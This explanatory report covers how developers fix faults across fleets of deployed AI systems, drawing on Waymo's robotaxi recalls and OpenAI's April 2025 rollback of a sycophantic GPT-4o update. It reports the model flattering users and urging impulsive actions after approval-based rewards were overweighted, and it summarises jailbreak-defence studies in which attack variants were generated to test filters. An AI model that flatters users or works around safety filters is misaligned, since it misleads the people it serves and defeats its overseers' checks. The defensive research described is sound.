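# Correcting deployed AI systems by fleet-wide update: security, trust and disclosure

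## What it means to correct a whole fleet at once

AI developers often deploy one system as many identical copies. Thousands of robotaxis run the same software, and one language model handles millions of conversations. A system's fleet is all of its deployed copies, whether they are vehicles, devices or sessions on a server. When the system misbehaves, its developer can often change the whole fleet within hours or days by sending an over-the-air update, which is a change to the software, model or settings delivered over a network.

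Many of these updates fix behavioural faults, which are repeatable ways in which a system acts against its developer's intent or the law, even though nothing has crashed or broken. For example, a chatbot may flatter its users, or a robotaxi may regularly drive past stopped school buses. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled its software over the school bus fault in December 2025.

Much of what a modern AI system does comes from its weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts until the system's outputs are good enough. Engineers can rarely identify the few weights that produce a given behaviour. A language model also receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary words that the developer places before every conversation. Conventional software surrounds both, including filters, maps and rules for when a self-driving car must contact a person.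 An update can replace any of these parts. Rewriting a system prompt may take minutes, while training new weights can take weeks.

### Who controls the update

How much of a fleet an update reaches depends on who holds the copies. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and people use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Most chatbots and many coding assistants work this way. When the provider changes the model, every user's messages go to the changed version. Users do not install anything and may not notice. Some providers, however, let business customers stay on a dated version for a while, and a company that builds a product on someone else's model usually writes its own system prompt.

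A robotaxi company owns its cars, so it controls both sending and installing updates. It can keep a car in the depot until the new software is installed, and it can stop the service while engineers work. Updates may still have to wait, since the middle of a trip is a bad time to replace driving software and a car without a connection cannot receive it.

When a manufacturer updates cars, phones or household robots, it depends on devices that its customers own and control. A phone may be switched off, a car may be parked in a garage without reception, and some owners put off installing updates for months. The manufacturer may correct most of the fleet quickly, while the remaining devices run the old version for much longer.

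A developer has the least control when it publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. Other people then run the model on their own machines, often after altering it. The developer can publish a corrected version and urge everyone to switch, but it cannot withdraw the old one and usually does not know who has it.

### Why identical copies share a fault

Two robotaxis on the same software release run exact copies of the same weights and rules, so they will tend to do the same thing in the same situation. Human drivers each learned separately, so one driver's bad habit at a broken traffic light is only weak evidence of how another driver will behave there.

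Suppose 800 human drivers meet an unusual situation on the same evening, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of mishandling it. About 8 of them will fail, and the number will almost never exceed 20. Suppose instead that the drivers are 800 exact copies of one driving system, and there is a 1 per cent chance that their shared software mishandles the situation. On 99 such evenings out of 100 no car fails, and on the remaining one all 800 do. The average is 8 failures in both cases, but a city can cope with 8 stalled cars far more easily than 800. Real fleets fall between these extremes, because the cars are at different junctions in different traffic, and a language model's replies also vary by chance.

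Because the copies are exact, a repair that works in one will generally work in the others once it reaches them, whereas 800 human drivers would each have to be retrained. A mistaken update spreads just as easily. In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, because the update had made the model excessively flattering.

### The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025

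On a Saturday shortly before Christmas 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The utility said the main outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked about two hours later, with some 130,000 customers affected (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city, and by evening Waymo's cars were stopped at junctions with their hazard lights on.

The cars' software treats a junction with dark traffic signals as a four-way stop, where every vehicle halts and then proceeds in turn. In some cases, a car also asks Remote Assistance, a team of people, to confirm that it is safe to go, and stays put until it gets an answer. Waymo (2026) described this process in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for robotaxi passenger services. The confirmation step had worked during smaller outages. It dated from the company's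 early deployment, when it had far fewer cars, according to Waymo's 23 December blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

It also worked for the first hours of this outage. Then, at about 5 pm, requests rose well beyond the usual volume and answers began to come late. The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing the following March that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) gives the size of the whole fleet at the time of the outage as more than 2,500 cars. That would be roughly one assistant to 35 cars, though the two figures come from different months and Waymo has declined to give the ratio.

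Such a ratio is workable while requests are rare and scattered. Suppose the staff can answer 100 requests a minute and 110 arrive. The backlog grows by 10 a minute, and after half an hour 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes three minutes to reach a person, even though the software in each car is doing what it did that morning. Waiting cars can also obstruct each other. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Staff might have had to free particular cars before others, which is difficult when the system handles every car as an independent case.

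Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. According to its filing, 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after over 96 per cent of those stops. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, noted after the March hearing that someone had to retrieve the car in at least 63 instances. Its summary also lists over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which appears to be a count of stops, since only 829 cars were there. Waymo fairly objects that the 1,593 stops include waits for ordinary congestion and other road conditions. The cars also successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

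The failures mattered more to the emergency services than the average did. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed jointly with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, reports 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. Incident reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service, so halting new trips did not by itself clear the streets. The agency concedes that its records cannot cleanly separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut.

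In its blog post, Waymo announced fleet-wide updates that would give the cars information about regional outages so they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". By the end of January, the company had a system to mark a region as blacked out, which reduces requests from cars there, and an internal alert for sudden jumps in requests about dark signals.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. Missy Cummings of George Mason University, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argued in the piece carried by Cyprus Mail that federal rules should require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Their diagnosis is compatible with Waymo's software update, because a queue overflows when there are too many requests or too few people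 to answer them, and a company can cut requests by software much faster than it can hire. But a car that sends fewer requests crosses more junctions without a human check, so the update's benefit depends on how often those checks had prevented a mistake.

The remedy also needs a working network. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage disrupted mobile phone networks as well as traffic lights. A car without a connection can't receive answers from staff or notice that its region is blacked out. An earthquake could disrupt both power and phone networks over a larger area. The city argues in its filing that emergency planning should grow with the number of cars, since the systemic risk grows too. The fleet has grown quickly, to over 4,000 cars in 15 US cities according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary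 of a Fast Company investigation.

### How a behavioural fault differs from an ordinary bug

An ordinary bug is a place where the code departs from what its programmer meant. The programmer finds the line, corrects it and reruns the input that caused the failure. Behavioural faults often cannot be fixed this way. In San Francisco there may have been no faulty line. Treating a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop was correct, asking a person in doubtful cases was cautious, and the staff could usually answer promptly. The trouble came from combining these at a scale nobody had designed for. In a language model, the cause may be spread over a great many weights, and a change that removes one behaviour can disturb others.

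A behavioural fault also tends to appear only in some situations. The confirmation requests caused no notable trouble in the early hours of the outage, and an engineer who tested one car at one dark junction would have found nothing wrong.

This makes it hard to prove that a fault is gone. If a fault occurs with probability *p* on each trip, the chance of *n* independent trips without it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance drops below 5 per cent only when *p* is above about 3/*n*. So 3,000 clean test trips rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only fault rates above about one in 1,000, and only if the test trips resemble the real ones. Waymo's California service runs tens of thousands of trips a day, according to its filing. A fault rate just under that limit could still produce ten or more failures daily.

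Waymo's experience on freeways illustrates the difficulty. In spring 2026, after videos circulated of its cars driving erratically in freeway construction zones, the company took them off the freeways. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reported that they were about to return at the end of July, after a six-week recall and a software update for construction work and emergency road closures. On 17 November, California ordered the cars off its freeways. The company linked the stoppage to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The resemblance between the two episodes is not enough to show whether the July repair was incomplete or the new encounters had a different cause.

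### From first report to public account

Work on a behavioural fault begins with a report, which may come from the developer's monitoring or from a passenger's phone video. The developer confirms that the behaviour repeats and estimates how many copies share it. It then limits the harm with a stopgap, such as suspending the service, and chooses which part of the system to change. Engineers test whether the change removes the fault without breaking anything else. They release it to a small share of the fleet, widen the release if no problems appear, and look for copies that the update has missed. All of this depends on a secure update channel (the people, build systems, keys and servers through which a change reaches the fleet), because an intruder there could alter every copy. The developer also has to decide what to tell users and when, and the law may require a report to the authorities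 even if the fault is already fixed. Outsiders may then check the correction, and the developer owes the public an account of what went wrong.

These tasks overlap in practice and can move at very different speeds. In San Francisco, dispatchers began calling the hotline at about 3 pm. Waymo suspended its service about three hours later and announced the fleet-wide updates after three days. It took much longer to explain what had happened. On 9 January 2026 the company's representative declined to tell the state commission how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo released the number of stops on 30 January, 41 days after the power cut. At the city's hearing on 2 March its managers apologised for the disruption but, according to SFCTA, still would not say how long the disabled cars had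 blocked traffic.

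## Limiting the harm and choosing which part of the system to change

When the first report of a fault arrives, the developer rarely knows the cause or how often the fault occurs, but may have only hours to decide whether the system can keep running as it is. Developers usually limit the harm with a stopgap first, because finding the cause can take weeks.

### Which reports count, and who decides

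Reports from monitoring, complaints or videos posted online rarely point clearly to a fault. A thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer may mean the answer was false, or only that the user disliked it. People who enjoy flattery may press thumbs-up, so a flattering model can draw fewer complaints than a candid one.

A single report matters more when the fleet is large. Waymo provides over half a million trips a week, according to a company statement in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 trips would therefore occur about five times a week, although a daily passenger would probably never see it.

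Engineers can compare the harm a stopgap prevents with the harm it causes. If a fleet makes *N* trips a day, the fault occurs on each trip with probability *p*, and the average failure does harm *h*, then a stopgap that stops a share *e* of the failures prevents *e* × *N* × *p* × *h* of harm a day. But it might also strand passengers or make a chatbot refuse reasonable questions. In the first hours *p* is mostly a guess, so the decision depends largely on how bad one failure can be. Engineers have reason enough to act if one car drives into a flood, but they can wait for better data if a chatbot overuses exclamation marks.

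If the fault is mild or very rare, the developer may keep the system running while it investigates. If the developer knows which situations trigger the fault, it can restrict the system to other situations. Switching the system off is the most thorough option, but it takes the service away from everyone who relies on it. Even that may not end the harm at once. Waymo's stalled cars kept blocking San Francisco's streets after the company suspended its service.

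A rollback is attractive when an update introduced the fault, because the developer already knows how the earlier version behaves. But it only works if an earlier version lacks the fault, and it also undoes the update's improvements.

Waymo splits these decisions between two groups. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes how they handled freeway construction zones. The Field Safety Committee can restrict where the cars drive. It did so on 19 May 2026, one day after seven cars entered freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Safety Board, which decides on recalls, reviewed the issue on 1 June, asked for more information and chose a recall on 8 June. This split lets Waymo stop dangerous driving within a day, before anyone has determined its cause or whether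 it is a legal defect.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. Its staff spent the next two days monitoring early usage and user feedback. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

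By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt as a stopgap. OpenAI says this reduced much of the harm but gives no figure. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. The faulty version had been fully released for about three days when the rollback began. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first public explanation, says 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so even a short episode could affect a great many conversations.

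#### How the reward signals combined

The problem came from how OpenAI had trained the update. The company starts with a model trained on a very large body of text, then trains it further on examples of good responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure things such as whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

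The April update added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' approval scores them at 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 80 per cent of the weight and approval has the rest, the candid reply scores higher overall, by 0.74 to 0.66. Now suppose that two separate changes each move 10 percentage points of weight from the primary signal to approval. The candid reply stays ahead after either change alone, but after both the flattering reply leads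 by 0.72 to 0.68, and training then repeatedly rewards flattery.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it is an early assessment. The company does not describe removing the changes one at a time to see which mattered. It says that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect.

#### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before releasing it. Its offline evaluations, which run the model on prepared sets of questions, generally looked good. But none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery, even though the company had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems.

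The company had also run A/B tests, which compare results from a small group of users given the new version with results from the old one. These users seemed to like the update, but the tests measured only thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well on such measures even if its advice has got worse. Neither the training nor the tests could reliably detect that decline, so a larger A/B test with the same measures would probably have made the company more confident in the same wrong conclusion.

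OpenAI's first explanation was that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Praise that is pleasant in one conversation may be harmful after a month of conversations, and a brief test can't detect that harm.

The best warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they had not identified flattery as the problem. The company released the update anyway because the quantitative results were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since said it will treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when it can't measure them well.

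The rollback ended the immediate harm but did not change the training method, and the same mix of rewards could have produced another flattering model. OpenAI therefore planned to change how it collects and uses feedback, giving much more weight to long-term satisfaction, and to revise its training techniques and system prompts.

### Waymo's flooded-road recall of 2026

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected that the water might be impassable, but the car just slowed down and kept going. The flood swept it into Salado Creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Nobody was hurt.

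That same day, Waymo stopped its cars from driving where and when faster roads were more likely to flood. It did this by combining weather-related controls with changes to the cars' maps, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The limits reached all 3,791 affected vehicles on 20 April. The company also suspended its San Antonio service, as FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* reported.

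Waymo could not solve this problem with a rollback because it had no recent version that it knew to be free of the fault. The recall covered driving systems produced since March 2022. Its engineers were still developing a new repair when its Safety Board decided on a recall on 24 April. Waymo says it filed the recall on 30 April, but the regulator's letter dates the report to 1 May and the published report is dated 6 May. The letter, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), is dated 11 May. It lists the remedy as "under development" and requires Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

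In the meantime, a car that met deep water on a fast road could still react as the San Antonio car had. The limits only reduced the chance of meeting deep water, and only where the weather data and maps showed the risk. On 20 May, Waymos ran into floodwater in Atlanta. AccuWeather describes a video of a car stalled on North Avenue with water near its headlights, and reports that a local journalist's Waymo drove through flooded roads several times and then left her stranded. Waymo paused its service in Atlanta and five other southern cities. The fault may not have been the same, since the recall concerned faster roads and AccuWeather doesn't give the speed limits of the Atlanta streets. Either way, a month after the first car was lost, the fleet still had no dependable protection against floods.

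A car can also be too cautious about water. In early May, witnesses told FOX 7 Austin that a Waymo had blocked traffic on a wet street in Austin while human drivers passed it in the next lane without trouble. On 18 November, the company paused its San Francisco service during a storm. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reported that several cars had caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets. A rule that stops the car at any standing water would therefore reduce the risk of driving into a flood but increase the risk of blocking traffic. A lasting repair has to help the car judge which water it can cross, which is much harder to build than a weather limit.

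### Changing the limits or the instructions

An operating limit changes where, when or for what purpose a system may run. A robotaxi operator may close a road on the fleet's map or set a level of rainfall at which the cars stop taking passengers. A chatbot's developer can switch off a feature or prevent the model from using a particular tool. The limit protects against every fault that would have appeared in the excluded situation, including undiscovered ones. It gives no protection in other situations, and people lose the service they would have had in the excluded one.

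A system prompt is almost as quick to change, and changing it lets the system keep working. Engineers can write "do not flatter the user" in a minute, and the model can apply the instruction to topics they never thought of. But the model does not always follow such instructions. Training that strongly rewarded flattery works against them, and so may a user who asks for praise. The new wording can also affect unrelated answers, since the same prompt precedes every conversation. A model told not to flatter may become curt or criticise good work.

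A change to a system prompt affects only the products that use that prompt. If another company has built a tutoring service on the same model with its own instructions, correcting ChatGPT's prompt won't fix the tutoring service. Because changing a few words in a prompt can alter millions of conversations within minutes, a developer has to control who may edit it.

### Filtering what goes in and what comes out

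A filter checks messages before they reach the model, or replies before they reach the user, and blocks those that look harmful. The simplest filters use written rules that match known patterns of text. Others are classifiers, which are models trained to sort messages into harmful and harmless. A rule is quick to write and its effects are easy to predict, but an attacker may avoid it by changing the wording. A classifier can recognise harmful wording that was not in its training data, but training and testing it takes longer than writing a rule.

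Cisco uses rules to block new attacks while it trains its classifiers to detect them. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's system for protecting language models. Software collects reports of new attacks every night and ranks them by urgency. An analyst then writes a rule for a suitable attack and tests it on a large store of earlier prompts to see which additional legitimate requests it would block. If the results are acceptable, the company releases the rule to customers gradually. Meanwhile, it generates examples of the attack and uses them to train a better classifier.

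Releasing an updated classifier takes several days to weeks, because retraining can unexpectedly change which harmless messages it blocks. Swanda and colleagues first run the new version alongside the old one and compare the two versions' decisions. Cisco never alters a released version, so it can return a customer to the previous filter immediately. The paper gives good reasons for using rules as a stopgap, but it does not report how many attacks they stop or how long it takes to protect customers from a new attack.

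An earlier experiment, *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), does provide such measurements. It tested how well a developer can block a type of attack after seeing only a few examples. It attacked GPT-4o and two smaller models with six published methods for getting language models to answer harmful requests. For each method, another language model wrote 1,000 variations on the examples the defenders had seen. Five defences then adapted using these variations and harmless questions.

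The best defence was a classifier that checked each message before it reached the main model. Given one example of each attack method, the classifier cut the success rate of new attacks of the same types by 99.6 per cent on average. For attacks altered in ways the examples did not cover, the reduction was 93.6 per cent.

Text-matching rules written automatically from a single example cut the success of familiar attacks more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of their effect than the classifier did when the attacks changed. Another defence added protective wording to the end of each user's message, much as a developer might adjust a prompt. It improved less from a single example than the classifier or the rules did, although it sometimes worked better on altered attacks than on the originals.

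Every defence also made the system refuse more harmless questions. The increase was very small for the classifier, partly because Peng and colleagues had set its threshold to keep refusals at their original level. They took the harmless questions for training and testing from the same collection of conversations, so refusals might rise further among users with different habits. The altered attacks covered only one round of adaptation, and a determined attacker would keep trying. The experiment also assumes that someone notices successful attacks soon after they happen, because the defences can't learn from them until then.

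These results concern people who deliberately misuse a model, and behavioural faults can be harder to filter. An ordinary question about a business plan may receive a flattering answer, and nothing in the question would reveal this, so the filter would have to check the answer. If it waits for the full text, the user can no longer watch the reply appear word by word. Checking the text as it appears avoids this, but the user may already have read the harmful part before the filter catches it.

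### Sending requests to another model

A provider of a hosted model can leave the faulty model unchanged and send its requests to another model. The GPT-4o rollback was the simplest case, since all traffic went to the previous model. The provider can also redirect only some conversations, such as those in which a user seems to be in distress, and let the faulty model handle the rest.

Partial routing keeps most of the benefits of the newer model, but the provider needs a way to identify the risky conversations. If it misses one, the user still gets the faulty model, and if it redirects too many, people may notice slower answers or a change in tone halfway through a conversation. The second model must also be free of the fault, which is uncertain if the same company trained both with similar data and rewards. The provider also needs enough computing capacity for the extra traffic, so switching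 to a model that is already available may still take time.

### Training the model again

Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a smaller set of examples. To reduce flattery, engineers might collect conversations in which a candid answer was better and train the model to prefer it. The training changes many weights slightly, and its effects can extend to conversations that were not among the examples, which is its main advantage over a rule or a list of banned phrases.

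The same breadth makes side effects hard to predict. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses abilities or knowledge as it learns something new. A model may also learn too broad a lesson, such as disagreeing with users even when they are right. The April update to GPT-4o was made by further training, and its flattery came from changes OpenAI intended as improvements.

Retraining from scratch lets a developer change the data and rewards that produced the fault. It is the most thorough option and usually the slowest and most expensive. It also produces what is in effect a new model, whose behaviour the developer has to test all over again. A developer facing a fault today will therefore rarely start with retraining, though it may include the correction in the next model it already planned to train.

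Getting a finished update to every car also takes time. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* on an earlier Waymo recall concerns cars that had hit chains, gates and similar barriers. Waymo released improved software on 7 November 2024, and it reached the whole fleet seven weeks later, on 26 December. The company told the regulator about nine additional collisions with such barriers, the last on 11 December, when part of the fleet still lacked the improved software.

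### Editing the weights directly

Because retraining is slow, researchers have looked for ways to change one piece of a model's knowledge directly. The best-known methods locate the part of the network that helps retrieve a fact, such as who holds a political office, and calculate a change to the weights there. If this worked reliably, a developer could correct a false statement without retraining the model.

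In these methods, a matrix of weights *W* works rather like a lookup table. It turns one list of numbers, the key *k*, which represents a subject, into another list, the value *v*, which helps the model produce the fact. The editor looks for a change Δ that gives the new value for the chosen key and leaves the values for other keys nearly as they were. A common approach is to minimise

λ₁‖(*W* + Δ)*K*₁ − *V*₁‖² + λ₂‖(*W* + Δ)*K*₀ − *V*₀‖².

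Here *K*₁ and *V*₁ hold the keys and values for the new facts, while *K*₀ and *V*₀ hold those for a large sample of the old ones. The first term measures how far the model is from learning the new facts, and the second measures how much the edit disturbs the old ones. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two terms. Because all these facts share the same weights, an edit that strongly imposes a new fact can disturb others.

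The damage can build up when a developer makes many edits one after another. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, made 10,000 edits to language models, one at a time. On a model with 8 billion weights, edits made with two established methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, stopped working after about 2,000 edits, and the model also became much worse at a simple test of whether a sentence was positive or negative.

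Liu and colleagues trace this to the growing size of the changes. The upper limit on the size of the weights rises in proportion to the number of edits if each edit ignores the earlier ones, but only logarithmically if the method is designed to protect them. They propose a method that gives the same result as calculating all the edits together, which keeps the limit constant under their assumptions.

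With that method, Qwen3-8B gave the new answer for 98.8 per cent of the edited facts after 1,000 edits and 91.3 per cent after 10,000. Its score on a broad test of knowledge fell only from 72.5 to 70.5 per cent. These are large improvements over the older methods. When the researchers rephrased the questions, it gave the new answer only 54.4 per cent of the time after 1,000 edits and 49.0 per cent after 10,000. A repair that fails for about half of all rewordings would not be enough for a dangerous fault. The results for rephrased questions were much better on a second set of facts, at 89.1 and 84.5 per cent, so success depends heavily on the kind of fact.

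The paper's scores for keeping unrelated answers the same are also low, at 11.3 per cent after 1,000 edits on the first set of facts and 38.2 per cent on the second. These scores are hard to reconcile with the paper's claim of high performance on all its measures. The table has no score for the unedited model, so it doesn't show how much of the shortfall came from the edits.

Other experiments found damage after far fewer edits. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), a test of edits to medical knowledge, MEMIT made LLaMA models produce nonsense such as random punctuation, while AlphaEdit kept most of their general abilities after 100 edits. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026) compared 1, 50, 100 and 200 edits on a model that handles medical images and text. Results after 50 edits were often close to those after one, but the damage was much clearer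 at 200. *SAKE* (2025), a study of models that process sound, found that successive edits could interfere with each other until a model stopped producing sensible output, and that a form of fine-tuning held up better. The safe number of edits therefore depends on the method and the model, so a developer cannot take it from someone else's experiment.

These studies mostly replace facts, but a behavioural fault may not come from any single fact. Flattery, for example, can appear in a conversation about poetry or tax, so there is no obvious key to look up. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to repairing behaviour, since it edits weights to stop a model from reciting memorised passages. It also includes useful tests for side effects, which check whether the model can still use the same words in other contexts, whether its predictions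 on random text have shifted, and whether it has become worse at general tasks. The researchers then apply 100 edits in three different orders, without undoing any of them, to see whether small side effects add up.

### Comparing the options

The table gives typical times and effects. Actual times vary with the system and with how much testing a developer requires.

| What the developer changes | How long it takes | How far it generalises | What it can break |
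|---|---|---|---|
| Operating limits and maps: where, when or for what the system may run | Hours; Waymo's flood limits went out on the day of the incident | To every fault in the excluded situations, but none outside them | Service for people in those situations |
| System prompt: standing instructions to a language model | Minutes to write, hours to release | To any topic, if the model follows the instruction | Tone and unrelated answers |
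| Filters: which messages or replies the system blocks | Rules can go out quickly; updated classifiers take days to weeks | Rules catch close copies; classifiers catch more variations | Legitimate requests |
| Routing: which model answers | About a day for the full GPT-4o rollback | As far as the other model is free of the fault | Newer abilities, speed and consistency |
| Fine-tuning: many weights, usually by small amounts | Days to weeks | Often to new situations that resemble the examples | Other abilities and learned behaviour |
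| Direct editing: selected weights | A short calculation, then longer testing | Unevenly, even to rewordings of the same question | Related facts, and general ability after many edits |
| Retraining: potentially all weights | Weeks to months | Potentially furthest, if it removes the cause | Any behaviour of the old model |

A developer can use several of these at once, as Waymo did for its freeway fault. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its fleet learned of closures and responded to them. Even so, on 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that marked closed lanes. According to NHTSA's copy of the filing, the software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

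After the second set of incidents, Waymo took the cars off freeways again and changed the driving software itself. The new version was better at recognising construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. The company also improved its information about planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a zone by mistake. It began installing the software on 16 June, four weeks after the restriction, and all its driverless cars had it by 29 June.

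This broader repair may still have been incomplete. In *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, published on the small technology site Meikuio, Hale (2026) reported a new recall in November after Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times. According to Hale, Waymo had no final remedy ready, so it was relying on the same stopgap as in May and keeping its cars off freeways.

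## Testing whether the repair works

Before releasing a new version of the system, a developer has to find out whether it removes the fault and whether it breaks anything that used to work. The developer usually has a collection of recorded failures to test against. Waymo has twice told the US regulator that all its affected cars had received a repair, once for mistakes around school buses and once for mistakes around freeway construction zones. Both times, its cars later made similar mistakes.

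### Checks before release

Engineers usually begin by replaying the failures. If a car drove past a school bus, they feed the sensor recordings from that trip to the new software and check whether it now keeps the car stopped. With a language model, they resend the messages that led to a bad answer. Replays take little effort, and a version that fails them is clearly not ready.

Passing tests on recorded failures is limited evidence that a repair works, because the engineers designed the change with those failures in front of them. The repair may handle a recorded case in which a bus stops on one side of the road and still fail when a bus stops on the other. Engineers can reduce this risk by setting some failures aside and testing on them only when the change is finished. Recordings also can't react to the new version. If the updated car brakes a second earlier, it will be in a different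 place for the rest of the scene, and the recorded images will no longer match what its cameras would see. Conversations have the same problem, since a user who got a different second reply might have written a different third message.

A simulation avoids this by rebuilding the scene so that the car moves as the new software directs and other road users respond. Engineers can also vary the scene, for example by adding rain or a child running late, and run thousands of versions overnight. But the simulated drivers and children behave only as the engineers' models predict, and the simulation can't reveal problems with anything left out. If the engineers assume that remote staff always answer a car's questions correctly, the simulation won't show what the car does after a wrong answer.

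Engineers run a regression suite to find out whether the change has broken something else. A regression is something that worked before an update and fails after it, and the suite is a stored set of cases the system should handle correctly. Engineers normally add a case after each fault, so the suite is good at catching old faults that return, but it can't catch a fault in a situation it doesn't include. A case can also miss a fault if it checks too little. For example, if a test ends once the car has stopped for a school bus, a car that sets off again two seconds later will pass.

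Developers also ask experienced people to try the new version and look for anything odd. These testers may notice problems that nobody thought to measure, as OpenAI's did before the GPT-4o release. But a small group of testers will encounter few rare situations. In a self-driving car, the test driver will also take over when something looks dangerous, and engineers then have to estimate what the car would have done next.

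### Waymo's school-bus recall

When a US school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign from its side. Drivers must stop and wait until the signals end. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on too early.

Waymo explains the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. The company had designed its cars to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. This feature began causing the fault after a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. The software then sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path.

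The new prediction method may have worked better in most traffic, and a test of prediction alone might have shown an improvement. The fault appeared only when the new predictions, the older feature and a stopped school bus came together. Waymo does not explain in the filing why its tests before the August release missed this combination.

The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo's monitoring detected the event, which the company later identified as the first known case. In October, engineers investigated why the cars were passing school buses more often, found the cause and wrote a change. On 30 October, the Field Safety Committee decided to send it as a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal release schedule. After the hotfix, cars no longer prioritize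 getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo says it validated the change successfully and installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November, but it does not describe the tests.

#### Violations during the rollout

Austin's school district has cameras on its buses that record drivers who pass illegally, so its figures are better than most. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, reports 19 violations by Waymo cars since the school year began, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a car passed a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five of the 19 came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November, assuring it that software updates were in place. The district concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as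 required".

The five later violations do not show whether the hotfix worked. Waymo began installing it on 5 November and finished on 17 November, so a car that passed a bus on 10 November may still have had the faulty version. The district's letter does not date each of the five violations. Waymo's filing links 12 citations to the fault, the last from 14 November, before the installation was complete. To judge the repair, Waymo would have to check which version each car was running at the time of its violation. The violations still count against Waymo's assurance to the district, because the update could not protect anyone from a car that had not yet received it.

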